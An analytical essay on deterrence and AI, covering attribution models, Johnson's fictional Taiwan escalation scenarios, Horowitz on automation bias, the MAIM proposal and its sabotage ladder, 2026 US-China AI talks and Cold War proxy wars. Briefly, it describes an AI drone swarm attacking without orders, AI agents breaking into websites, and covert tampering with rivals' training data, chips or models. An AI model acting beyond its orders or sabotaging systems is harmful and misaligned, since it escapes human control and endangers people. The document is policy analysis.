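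Scholars usually think it is easier to discourage an adversary from attacking in general than to stop a particular attack in a crisis. Lonergan adds that cyber operations may differ from conventional warfare in this respect. Great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity as a whole but have done better at deterring specific attacks in certain contexts, and she thinks the same may hold for military AI. This is close to the red-line reading, in which governments tolerate a steady level of harm and make threats only about particular acts.

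### Who did it

Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. A missile's origin is usually clear, but a hacker can work through other people's computers and leave misleading traces. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this problem with several potential attackers and one defender. After an attack, the defender receives an imperfect signal about who was responsible. It can retaliate against one or more of the potential attackers, but wants to hit only the guilty.

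In a model where the defender cannot be sure who attacked it, attackers encourage one another without any agreement between them. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. The model still has only one equilibrium, a level of attacks at which no one gains by changing their behavior.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a defender has two rivals, A and B, and each attacks in 10 percent of months. The traces never distinguish them, so after an attack the defender thinks each is 50 percent likely to be guilty, ignoring months when both attack. It retaliates against any rival it thinks is at least 40 percent likely to be guilty. Now A begins to attack in 30 percent of months. The defender's suspicion of B falls to 10 / (30 + 10), or 25 percent, so it no longer retaliates against B. B can nearly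 double its own attacks, to just under 20 percent of months, before suspicion of it reaches 40 percent again. B's extra attacks also slightly reduce the defender's suspicion of A.

Better detection does not always help the defender. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence improves when a defender detects more attacks without becoming less able to tell who carried them out, or when it has fewer false alarms. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a National Interest essay based on the same reasoning, explains that a defender may do better not to detect attacks that are so hard to attribute that it would hesitate to retaliate, because it can then be more certain about the attacks it does detect.

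The essay also warns that if the United States focuses its retaliation on China and Russia, it tempts other adversaries to become more aggressive. Great-power rivalry can therefore free smaller states to act even without a stable balance between the great powers, as long as China and Russia are such obvious suspects that others escape notice.

The model does not deal with AI, but AI could make attribution harder. More states would be able to mount an attack, which would add suspects. If several of them used the same commercial or openly available system, investigators would lose some of the habits and errors they now use to recognise a particular group. But AI could also help investigators compare far more evidence. The model suggests that such tools would strengthen deterrence only if they did not also raise false alarms or lead the defender to blame the wrong state.

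Anonymity is less useful for coercion than for spying, because coercion requires a demand, which can reveal who made it. Suppose hackers shut down Indian dams and demanded that India restore the Indus Waters Treaty. India could guess that Pakistan was responsible without tracing the computers, and could threaten something Pakistan valued. The ability to hide cyberattacks is therefore likely to increase theft and harassment more than coercion.

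Doubt about who carried out an attack does not always prevent retaliation. India published little evidence linking Pakistan to the Pahalgam killings before it bombed Pakistani territory. If a government responded to a cyber attack in the same way, a third party could provoke a war between two rivals by imitating one of them.

### Johnson's case against a reliable ceiling

The cyber version of the paradox assumes a ceiling on conflict that both sides expect not to be crossed. In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues that this ceiling is an illusion once nuclear powers fight each other with AI. He rejects the red-line reading in favour of the brinkmanship reading, and thinks that AI makes a loss of control more likely.

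He gives three reasons. AI shortens the time leaders have to think and find a way out. It adds confusion to fighting that already spans land, sea, air, space and computer networks at once. It also creates new kinds of error, since its advice is inferred from patterns in data, and people under pressure may misunderstand that advice or rely on it too much.

Better information does not necessarily make leaders safer. Johnson cites Jervis's point that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Leaders who trust their AI to warn them in time might likewise take more risks. Johnson also points to October 2023, when Israeli intelligence misjudged Hamas's intentions and capabilities despite its world-class interception of communications.

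No nuclear powers have fought an AI-enabled war, so Johnson wrote two fictional scenarios about Taiwan to test assumptions. He says they neither predict nor prove anything.

The first is a "flash war" in 2030. Both the United States and China have rushed AI advisory systems into service without fully testing them. A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel and sinks it, and false stories and cyber intrusions spread within minutes. The American system classifies movements of Chinese missile launchers as a serious threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends an unmanned bomber over the strait. The Chinese system then warns that the United States may attack first and recommends a limited conventional strike on American bases such as Guam, which Chinese leaders approve. The American system detects the coming attack and, less than 90 minutes after the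 collision, recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions die, and the systems' designers cannot fully explain the recommendations.

The second scenario begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones, low on power and out of contact with its commanders, receives a warning about an American aircraft carrier. The swarm attacks on its own and cripples the ship. The United States responds with a conventional raid on the Yulin naval base, where China keeps nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing takes the raid for an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific near Hawaii, to disable electronics and signal the United States to stop.

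Both stories show plausible ways for a limited clash to grow. A misreading like the one in the second story happened in 2019, if Indian and Pakistani officials were sincere when they told Washington that the other side was preparing nuclear weapons. But the stories' outcomes are weak evidence, because the writer of a scenario decides how it ends. Johnson says the stories support the brinkmanship reading, although they can show only that escalation is conceivable. He admits that leaders in the first story might have avoided the war by taking more time to think, and that fiction of this kind relies on hypotheses that nobody can disprove.

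A war game he cites is better evidence for his view. In 2022 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, simulated a war over Taiwan and found that escalation could quickly get out of control as each side crossed red lines it did not know about. The participants were people making real choices, but they had nothing at stake.

The second scenario, an invasion of Taiwan, also starts far above the level of violence that the paradox is about, because it would be a major war from its first day. It is closer to the Soviet attack on Western Europe that Snyder's readers feared than to a raid in Kashmir or the theft of data. Only the collision at sea in the first scenario tests whether a minor incident can escalate past the ceiling.

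The policy paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) retells both stories with different plots. In the collision story, Chinese and Taiwanese systems are set against each other, Taiwan's missile batteries deploy automatically, and a nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the invasion story, an American ship's AI mistakes a reconnaissance flight for an attack and fires first. China's systems then recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before human operators fully understand the situation.

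The two stories illustrate different dangers. In the 2024 flash war story, political and military leaders approve the decisive steps, and the danger is that they trust bad advice. In the later invasion story, machines act before people can intervene. Requiring a human to approve every nuclear launch would address the second danger but might do nothing about the first, since the leaders in the flash war did approve the decisive steps.

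### Horowitz on who would take the risk

Johnson's first scenario assumes that both governments have connected AI to their nuclear command networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, asks when a government would want to do that. He defines strategic stability more broadly than Kapur does, calling a situation stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first or escalate unless it deliberately chooses war.

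He argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously. Automating a warning or launch system might save minutes, but it would make the system less reliable. A government that knows its submarines will survive an attack can wait and check whether a warning is real, while one that thinks it could lose its arsenal or leadership within minutes might accept a higher risk of error.

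Horowitz also thinks many warnings about AI assume careless armed forces. Commanders want weapons that work and that they can control. The 2022 US nuclear policy required a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. These commitments make the flash war less likely than Johnson's starting assumptions suggest, although an AI adviser with no access to launch systems could still mislead a president.

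Horowitz takes that danger seriously. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a task without help did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

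An AI nuclear warning system would be especially prone to error because its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was at fault. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI that was almost always right might have believed the warning.

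Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three periods. At first people trust it too much, and automation bias is most dangerous then. After disappointments or accidents they trust it less than it deserves, and may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come to match what the technology can do. He does not say how long each period lasts, and a crisis during the first could do the damage that Johnson fears. Better training can shorten that first period, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew little about AI were more prone to overconfidence.

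Horowitz's argument answers Johnson's first scenario better than the second. In the 2024 version of the invasion, no AI controls a nuclear weapon. The danger comes from drones that attack without orders and an American raid on a base that matters to both conventional and nuclear war. High confidence in the US arsenal would not have prevented the drone attacks or the raid. Horowitz accepts that conventional uses of AI could put pressure on strategic stability even if every government kept its nuclear systems safe, and that shared command networks add to this pressure.

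AI could also reduce the confidence his argument depends on. Drones and sensors that follow mobile missile launchers or submarines might make a second-strike force look vulnerable. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors and better batteries. According to Lonergan, the researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI may help deception more than surveillance, which would make a disarming strike harder to plan and allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

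Horowitz writes that the military use of AI is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on strategic stability. His reasoning is sound for a government that weighs gains against risks, but he allows that an autocratic leader who distrusts his own officers might automate to make sure that they carry out a launch order.

The same argument is less reassuring for regional rivals. Horowitz suggests that nuclear powers that feel highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might be more tempted by automation than the United States. India's strikes on airfields across Pakistan in May 2025 could have increased that temptation. Pakistan's recessed posture reduces it, because saving minutes matters little when the weapons are not ready to fire. That would change if Pakistan kept short-range missiles such as the Nasr ready to fire during a crisis.

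Horowitz proposes that nuclear states agree to keep humans in control of launch decisions, and that they share information about autonomous systems, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about naval encounters under their Incidents at Sea Agreement. He expects the states least sure of their second-strike forces to be the least willing to give up automatic triggers.

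## Deterrence between AI powers, as proposed since 2025

Horowitz and Johnson ask what AI could do to an existing nuclear balance. Other writers have proposed that great powers could also deter each other from building the most powerful AI. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought decisive superiority in AI.

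"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the current situation as well as a proposal. It argues that states can sabotage a large AI project far more easily than its owner can protect it, so the great powers already deter one another and only need to recognise it.

### What MAIM would deter

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone possessed it could design new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyber weapon, but they would keep a working nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape that deterrent too, perhaps by locating every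 submarine and mobile launcher. The state and its rivals would then no longer be mutually vulnerable, so the paradox would not apply to them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI without people, as the most worrying way for one state to gain a decisive lead. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone else to close.

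People could also lose control of such a process, which would endanger every country. Other governments therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the developer keeps control, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that those governments would disable it before learning the outcome.

They support this with two Cold War examples. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both show that people contemplate prevention when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. But the United States attacked neither country, and both acquired the bomb, so the examples also count against the claim that governments will act.

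### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that a state could climb until the rival project stopped:

1. Espionage, such as reading the messages of an AI company's staff.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, chips or the model itself, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyber attacks on a datacentre's cooling system or on the power plants that supply it.
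4. Physical attacks on datacentres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They doubt that states would need to attack datacentres physically, because hackers could disrupt training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and the damage could pass for an ordinary fault. A developer could bury its datacentre to shield it from missiles, but this would be expensive, construction might take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could damage the site before it opened.

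This form of deterrence would need maintenance, as nuclear deterrence did. Rivals would have to make clear which steps they might take, so that nobody mistook a cyber attack on a datacentre for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways to sabotage AI projects by cyber attack, because a state without them might resort to missiles. Companies would build large datacentres far from cities. Governments would stop the smuggling of AI chips, since extremists or a reckless regime might ignore the threat of sabotage.

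They also want governments to agree not to fortify datacentres, and compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. Each superpower had accepted that its own vulnerability helped keep the other from striking first. They also propose inspections, which would let a state check that a rival's computers were running ordinary consumer services before attacking them. They expect the standoff to be temporary and hope it will give rivals a reason to accept inspections.

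### What nuclear deterrence has that MAIM lacks

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD, which worked even when those assumptions did not fully hold. They base their case on features of AI and use the nuclear parallel only to explain it. The comparison still matters here because the stability–instability paradox depends on a balance that both sides trust.

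A bid for superiority in AI is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. The clearest line that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is the start of an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. A company could move gradually from assisted research to recursion by giving its AI systems a little more of the work each month, and most of the change would happen inside its own computers. Two intelligence agencies with the same reports might disagree about whether the company had crossed the line.

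Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines, although they agree that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too vague to serve as one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down the power grid to test where that threshold lies. This is weak evidence that vague lines deter, since rivals may have had little to gain from a blackout. The South Asian precedent is less comforting, because Pakistan left its conditions for nuclear use vague and Indian officers designed Cold Start to avoid triggering them.

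Satellites can find a large datacentre, as they can a missile silo, because it covers a wide area and gives off a lot of heat, but they can't show what its computers are doing. The cyberweapons meant to deter a rival are even harder to see, because a way into a rival's network loses its value once a state reveals it. Jason Ross Arnold, one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer, warned that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch governments off guard.

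Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An AI would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. It requires considerable cooperation from a government that fears sabotage, because inspectors could use what they learn about a datacentre's vulnerabilities to attack it.

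### Acting before it is too late

A nuclear deterrent works because it can survive the attack it is meant to prevent. Sabotage of a rival's AI project, by contrast, has to come before the project succeeds, since a state with superintelligence might be able to secure its networks and disarm its opponents. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objected that retaliation would be less reliable under MAIM than under MAD, and the attacker harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM depends on neither reliable retaliation nor identifying the attacker, because states would attack a project as soon as they saw it as an imminent threat. They compared this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

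Their answer resolves the objection about retaliation but makes timing more important. If a threat works only until the rival succeeds, each government must decide how long to risk waiting. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. A government unsure which estimate is right would still have reason to act early. During the Cold War, weapons that could survive an attack eased a similar pressure to strike first. That solution is unavailable under MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

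Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to signal in advance when they would turn to harsher sabotage and to keep talking to each other, which could reduce the pressure. They concede that poor visibility could lead to early or miscalculated attacks, but argue that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. The race does explain the motive to attack. But they also want states to improve their means of sabotage, and a government with a well-prepared attack can act on a mistaken report more easily than one that has prepared nothing.

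The Iranian comparison also offers limited encouragement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm as an example of covert sabotage. It damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, yet the United States was still trying to stop the programme in 2025. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons with which to threaten the United States, and it can also sabotage American AI projects in return.

### Whether the threat would be enough

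Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, and his colleagues raised what may be the most damaging objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argued that a state which gives up its AI project faces "essentially the same costs" as one whose project is sabotaged. Since it loses the project either way, it might as well try, whereas under MAD a state that refrains from a nuclear attack avoids the destruction of its cities.

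A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a bid for superintelligence costs a country 10 and that success would be worth 1,000. Without interference the bid succeeds one time in five, and giving up is worth 0. If rivals stop the bid with probability s, it is worth

200(1 − s) − 10.

The country should therefore try unless the chance of sabotage, s, is above 95 percent. If rivals also impose sanctions or damage other assets whenever they stop the bid, and the country loses another 100 as a result, the bid is worth 190 − 300s. A chance of sabotage above about 63 percent then deters it.

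Rehman and his colleagues are right as long as the loss of the programme is the only penalty. The highest steps on MAIM's ladder add a further penalty because they include threats against other assets. Those steps are the most likely to deter, but they also bring two nuclear powers close to open war. The safer steps may do little more than delay a determined rival.

The result also depends on what leaders think would happen if they won. If there were no sabotage, but half of the successful bids ended with nobody in control of the AI, at a loss of 1,000, the gains and losses would cancel and the country would lose only the 10 it spent. A government that believed this would need no deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people would probably lose control of a full-speed recursion, but they also warn that leaders who feared defeat might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Giving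 up would then be worth less than 0 in the calculation, because a rival might win instead, so the threat of sabotage would have to be stronger.

Some critics describe the prize as potentially infinite, which would make a bid for superintelligence worthwhile at any odds. But the loss from an uncontrollable superintelligence could be equally unlimited. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement by AI could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If governments side with Wildeford and Delaney, they have less reason to race and less reason to risk a war by sabotaging a rival.

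Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even if deterrence failed. A rival that raced anyway would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew that these would provoke the harshest sabotage. If it ignored every warning, other governments would learn that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real but limited to slowing the rival down and learning more about it. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that governments could then consider "sober next steps", which leaves open whether to fight.

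### Sabotage as the kind of attack the paradox predicts

The lower steps of the ladder resemble the small attacks described in the paradox. In the nuclear case, those attacks are separate from the deterrent, as when Pakistan's soldiers occupied the heights above Kargil without using its nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, the small attacks are the deterrent, or at least the proof that it is real. If the United States and China regularly damaged each other's training runs, it would be hard to tell whether deterrence was working or had collapsed.

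MAIM would also depend on the nuclear balance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM adds a second shared vulnerability to MAD without replacing it. Washington could risk sabotaging a Chinese training run only if it expected that Beijing would not respond with a war that might turn nuclear. The more both governments trusted the nuclear balance, the safer such sabotage would look. This applies Snyder's reasoning to datacentres, and it assumes that a limited attack will stay limited.

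Under MAIM, the target is an AI project that might end the nuclear balance. A government that thought it had one last chance to prevent a rival's monopoly might accept more risk than any government would over a small area of disputed territory. The project's owner might think it just as necessary for its own survival and retaliate hard. For this reason, some critics say that the stability–instability paradox would not hold under MAIM, since there would be no dependable stability at the nuclear level. The criticism seems right about the later stages of a race, when a breakthrough looks close. In the earlier stages, governments could still rely on the nuclear balance, and the paradox would lead us to expect frequent, mostly covert sabotage.

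Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and colleagues want every government to know that its rivals are ready to attack its projects, so that nobody misreads such an attack. But the steps they recommend to minimize diplomatic trouble work best when the victim never notices. A company that blames a failed training run on faulty software does not learn that it crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can themselves serve as warnings, but this is true only if the victim detects the attacks and attributes them correctly.

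If governments expect sabotage, a company whose training run fails by accident may also blame a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if it could never identify the saboteur. That holds for the decision to start a project, but after an attack, a government that wants to retaliate has to choose a target. The model by Baliga and colleagues shows how suspicion of one likely culprit can encourage others to attack. Russia has a weak AI programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Chinese sabotage would give Russia an example to follow and make China a likely suspect if Russia attacked.

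The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. They expect international norms to shift towards their view as governments come to understand superintelligence. But a state that builds superintelligence will probably also claim self-defence, perhaps against a rival that would otherwise build it first. India and Pakistan have both described their strikes as defensive since 2019, but this did not stop either from retaliating.

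### What the United States and China have agreed

By the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a regime like MAIM. They had begun to talk about AI, mostly through officials who deal with trade. They held a first dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it.

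Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also used the term "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and not a reference to the systems Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

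Neither summary defined an incident. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it unclear how, if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. MAIM would make such assurances harder to believe, because a government that had ordered sabotage would also call it an accident.

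The US and Chinese armed forces opened a separate track, a working group on crisis communication. It first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but the American side gave no details of any agreement. Military hotlines between the two countries have an uneven record. China suspended one in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, the sort of crisis in which both countries would need it.

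Bessent said on 10 November that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

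This understanding is wider than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese account says that AI should always remain under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it specifies no limits on military systems. American officials did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If the two governments kept to it, the understanding would reduce the danger of machines that attack without orders, as in Johnson's story of the drone swarm. It would not restrict MAIM, because a person can order every step on the ladder of sabotage.

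UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

The talks cover a small part of what Hendrycks and colleagues consider necessary. An incident channel could help a government explain or deny an attack. The two countries have not agreed on a ladder of responses, on inspections of datacentres, or on which AI projects would be intolerable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

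The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in November it tightened the rules on renting computing power abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict chip controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and reckless regimes. The American restrictions also help the United States stay ahead of China, which could make Beijing more afraid of an American monopoly.

The United States and China have said more about the danger they share from nuclear weapons than about the danger they share from AI. In Shenzhen, they and Russia jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). They issued no similar declaration about a race for decisive superiority in AI. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best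 defence against dangerous Chinese models.

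## Would great-power AI deterrence license regional coercion?

If the United States and China came to deter each other from racing for superiority in AI, smaller states would have to decide what that meant for their own quarrels. By Snyder's reasoning, some of them would feel freer to attack. The argument has four premises:

1. Great powers fear a confrontation with each other over AI, because it could lead to sabotage and then to war.
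2. They therefore tolerate hostile acts that fall short of a bid for AI superiority, including acts by each other's allies and clients.
3. Regional governments know this and expect it to last.
4. They therefore use AI-enabled coercion, cyber operations and proxies against their rivals more than they otherwise would.

Nobody has yet observed an AI deterrence regime between great powers, so any claim about its effect on regional conflict is an inference from older cases and theory.

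The main difference from South Asia is who owns the deterrent. India and Pakistan each hold the weapons that deter the other, so a Pakistani general who plans a raid risks Pakistani cities. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the AI projects open to sabotage would be American and Chinese. A regional government that attacked its neighbour would be taking a risk that depended on how much two other governments feared each other. Those two governments might also suffer for its mistake, which gives them a reason to stop it. Cold War proxy wars are therefore a closer precedent than Kargil.

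### What the great powers would have to tolerate

The United States and China already have reason to avoid war because each can hit the other with nuclear weapons. If this danger keeps Washington from punishing a Chinese partner for attacking a neighbour, it did so before anyone proposed MAIM. Great powers may well fear a confrontation over AI too, but that fear would license regional coercion only if it made them more cautious than nuclear weapons already do.

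It is not obvious why AI deterrence between great powers would license regional coercion. Suppose a Chinese partner shuts down the power grid of an American partner, and Washington retaliates against the attacker. No Chinese AI project is at stake, so Beijing has no direct reason to sabotage an American datacentre. The dispute could still spread to AI, because a government that had already prepared to sabotage a rival's datacentres might find this a convenient way to retaliate for something else. A dispute over AI could also spread to other matters, since Hendrycks and colleagues put threats against targets unrelated to AI on the highest step of their ladder of sabotage.

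Some regional attacks would directly affect AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the targets of covert sabotage and describe Taiwan as central to chip production. If hackers working for a regional government damaged a chip factory in Taiwan, Washington might suspect Beijing and treat the attack as a move against American AI. Great powers would have little reason to tolerate such attacks. If AI deterrence did license regional coercion, it would more plausibly license attacks on a neighbour's ports, pipelines or border posts.

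MAIM also leaves out most regional powers. The threat of sabotage is meant for great powers, and the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are meant for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Countries such as India, Turkey and Saudi Arabia belong to none of these groups. If one of them used capable AI against a neighbour without seeking global superiority, it would not trigger the threatened sabotage.

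How much coercion a great power tolerates also depends on how much it values the victim. Defense Priorities (2025), an American research organisation that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that extended deterrence is less credible when the defender has no vital interest in the country it protects. A promise to answer a cyber attack on a minor partner would be harder to believe than a promise to answer an invasion.

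American promises to defend allies are also losing credibility for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), the 2026 US National Defense Strategy kept nuclear protection for NATO but expected allies to provide their own conventional deterrence. The administration's threat to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, further weakened confidence in those promises. If regional attacks increased in the next few years, this loss of confidence could explain the increase as well as AI deterrence could.

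### Korea: a client asks permission

Concordiam's *Strategic Competition, World Order and the Recurring Role of Proxies* repeats the standard account of Cold War proxy wars, that the superpowers armed and led others to avoid a direct clash that might turn nuclear. This explains why they fought through proxies, but it doesn't establish that the wars would not have happened without the risk of nuclear war. For Korea, historians can now check what the leaders thought in Soviet records of Joseph Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader.

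In 1949 both superpowers held their clients back. Kim asked Stalin in March for permission to invade South Korea. Stalin refused because the northern army was not clearly stronger, American troops were still in the South, and an attack across the agreed dividing line would give the United States a reason to interfere (Weathersby 2002, *Should We Fear This?*). In October he rebuked his ambassador for letting North Korean troops attack southern positions on the border. South Korea also wanted to invade the North. The general commanding the American military advisers there said he had warned the South Koreans that if they attacked, his advisers would leave and American economic aid would stop.

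Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. By then American troops had left Korea, the communists had won the civil war in China, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. A Soviet summary of his talks with Kim that April lists his reasons. The Americans had not fought to save their side in China, and he expected the new Soviet–Chinese alliance to make them more hesitant. Information from the United States indicated that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere", and he thought the Soviet bomb reinforced this mood. He also told Kim not to expect Soviet troops and to get Mao Zedong's approval first.

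The Korean War comes closer to the licensing argument than any other Cold War case. The Soviet Union decided that the United States was less likely to intervene, partly because of the new Soviet bomb, and let North Korea attack. But the bomb was a minor reason. Weathersby thinks the information from the United States mattered most, and that it probably came from a secret American strategy paper that left the Asian mainland outside the US defence perimeter. There was also no stable nuclear balance in 1950. Jennings, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, calls the United States "supreme and peerless" in atomic power at the time.

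Stalin and Kim also misjudged the American response in Korea. Kim expected to win in three days, before the Americans could react, but the United States sent troops and fifteen other countries joined it. The licensing argument assumes that regional governments know what great powers will tolerate, but Kim did not know, and neither did Stalin, even with spies in the West.

The historian Matray (2021) emphasises Kim's initiative, with Stalin reluctantly supporting the invasion after Kim persuaded him that victory would be quick and easy. If so, Korean ambitions caused the war, and Stalin's estimate of the American mood determined when it began.

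Fear of a larger war more clearly affected how the superpowers fought once the war had begun. President Harry Truman worked to confine the fighting to Korea. Soviet and American pilots fought each other, and both governments kept quiet about it. Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* describes such silence as tacit collusion between rivals who each knew what the other was doing, and says that Carson found similar behaviour in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Weathersby adds that once Stalin saw that the war would stay in Korea, he was happy to let it continue until his death in 1953. Superpower caution may therefore have prolonged the war, though it had not caused it.

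### Vietnam and Angola

Vietnam is weak evidence that nuclear stability starts wars. Vietnamese communists began to fight the French for independence in 1946, three years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and Stalin recognised their government only in early 1950. The Soviet arsenal didn't keep the United States out, which eventually sent about half a million troops. Fear of a wider war did limit what those troops did, and they never invaded North Vietnam. The Vietnamese communists valued victory so highly that they accepted massive American intervention, so we shouldn't assume that a regional government considers only the chance of intervention.

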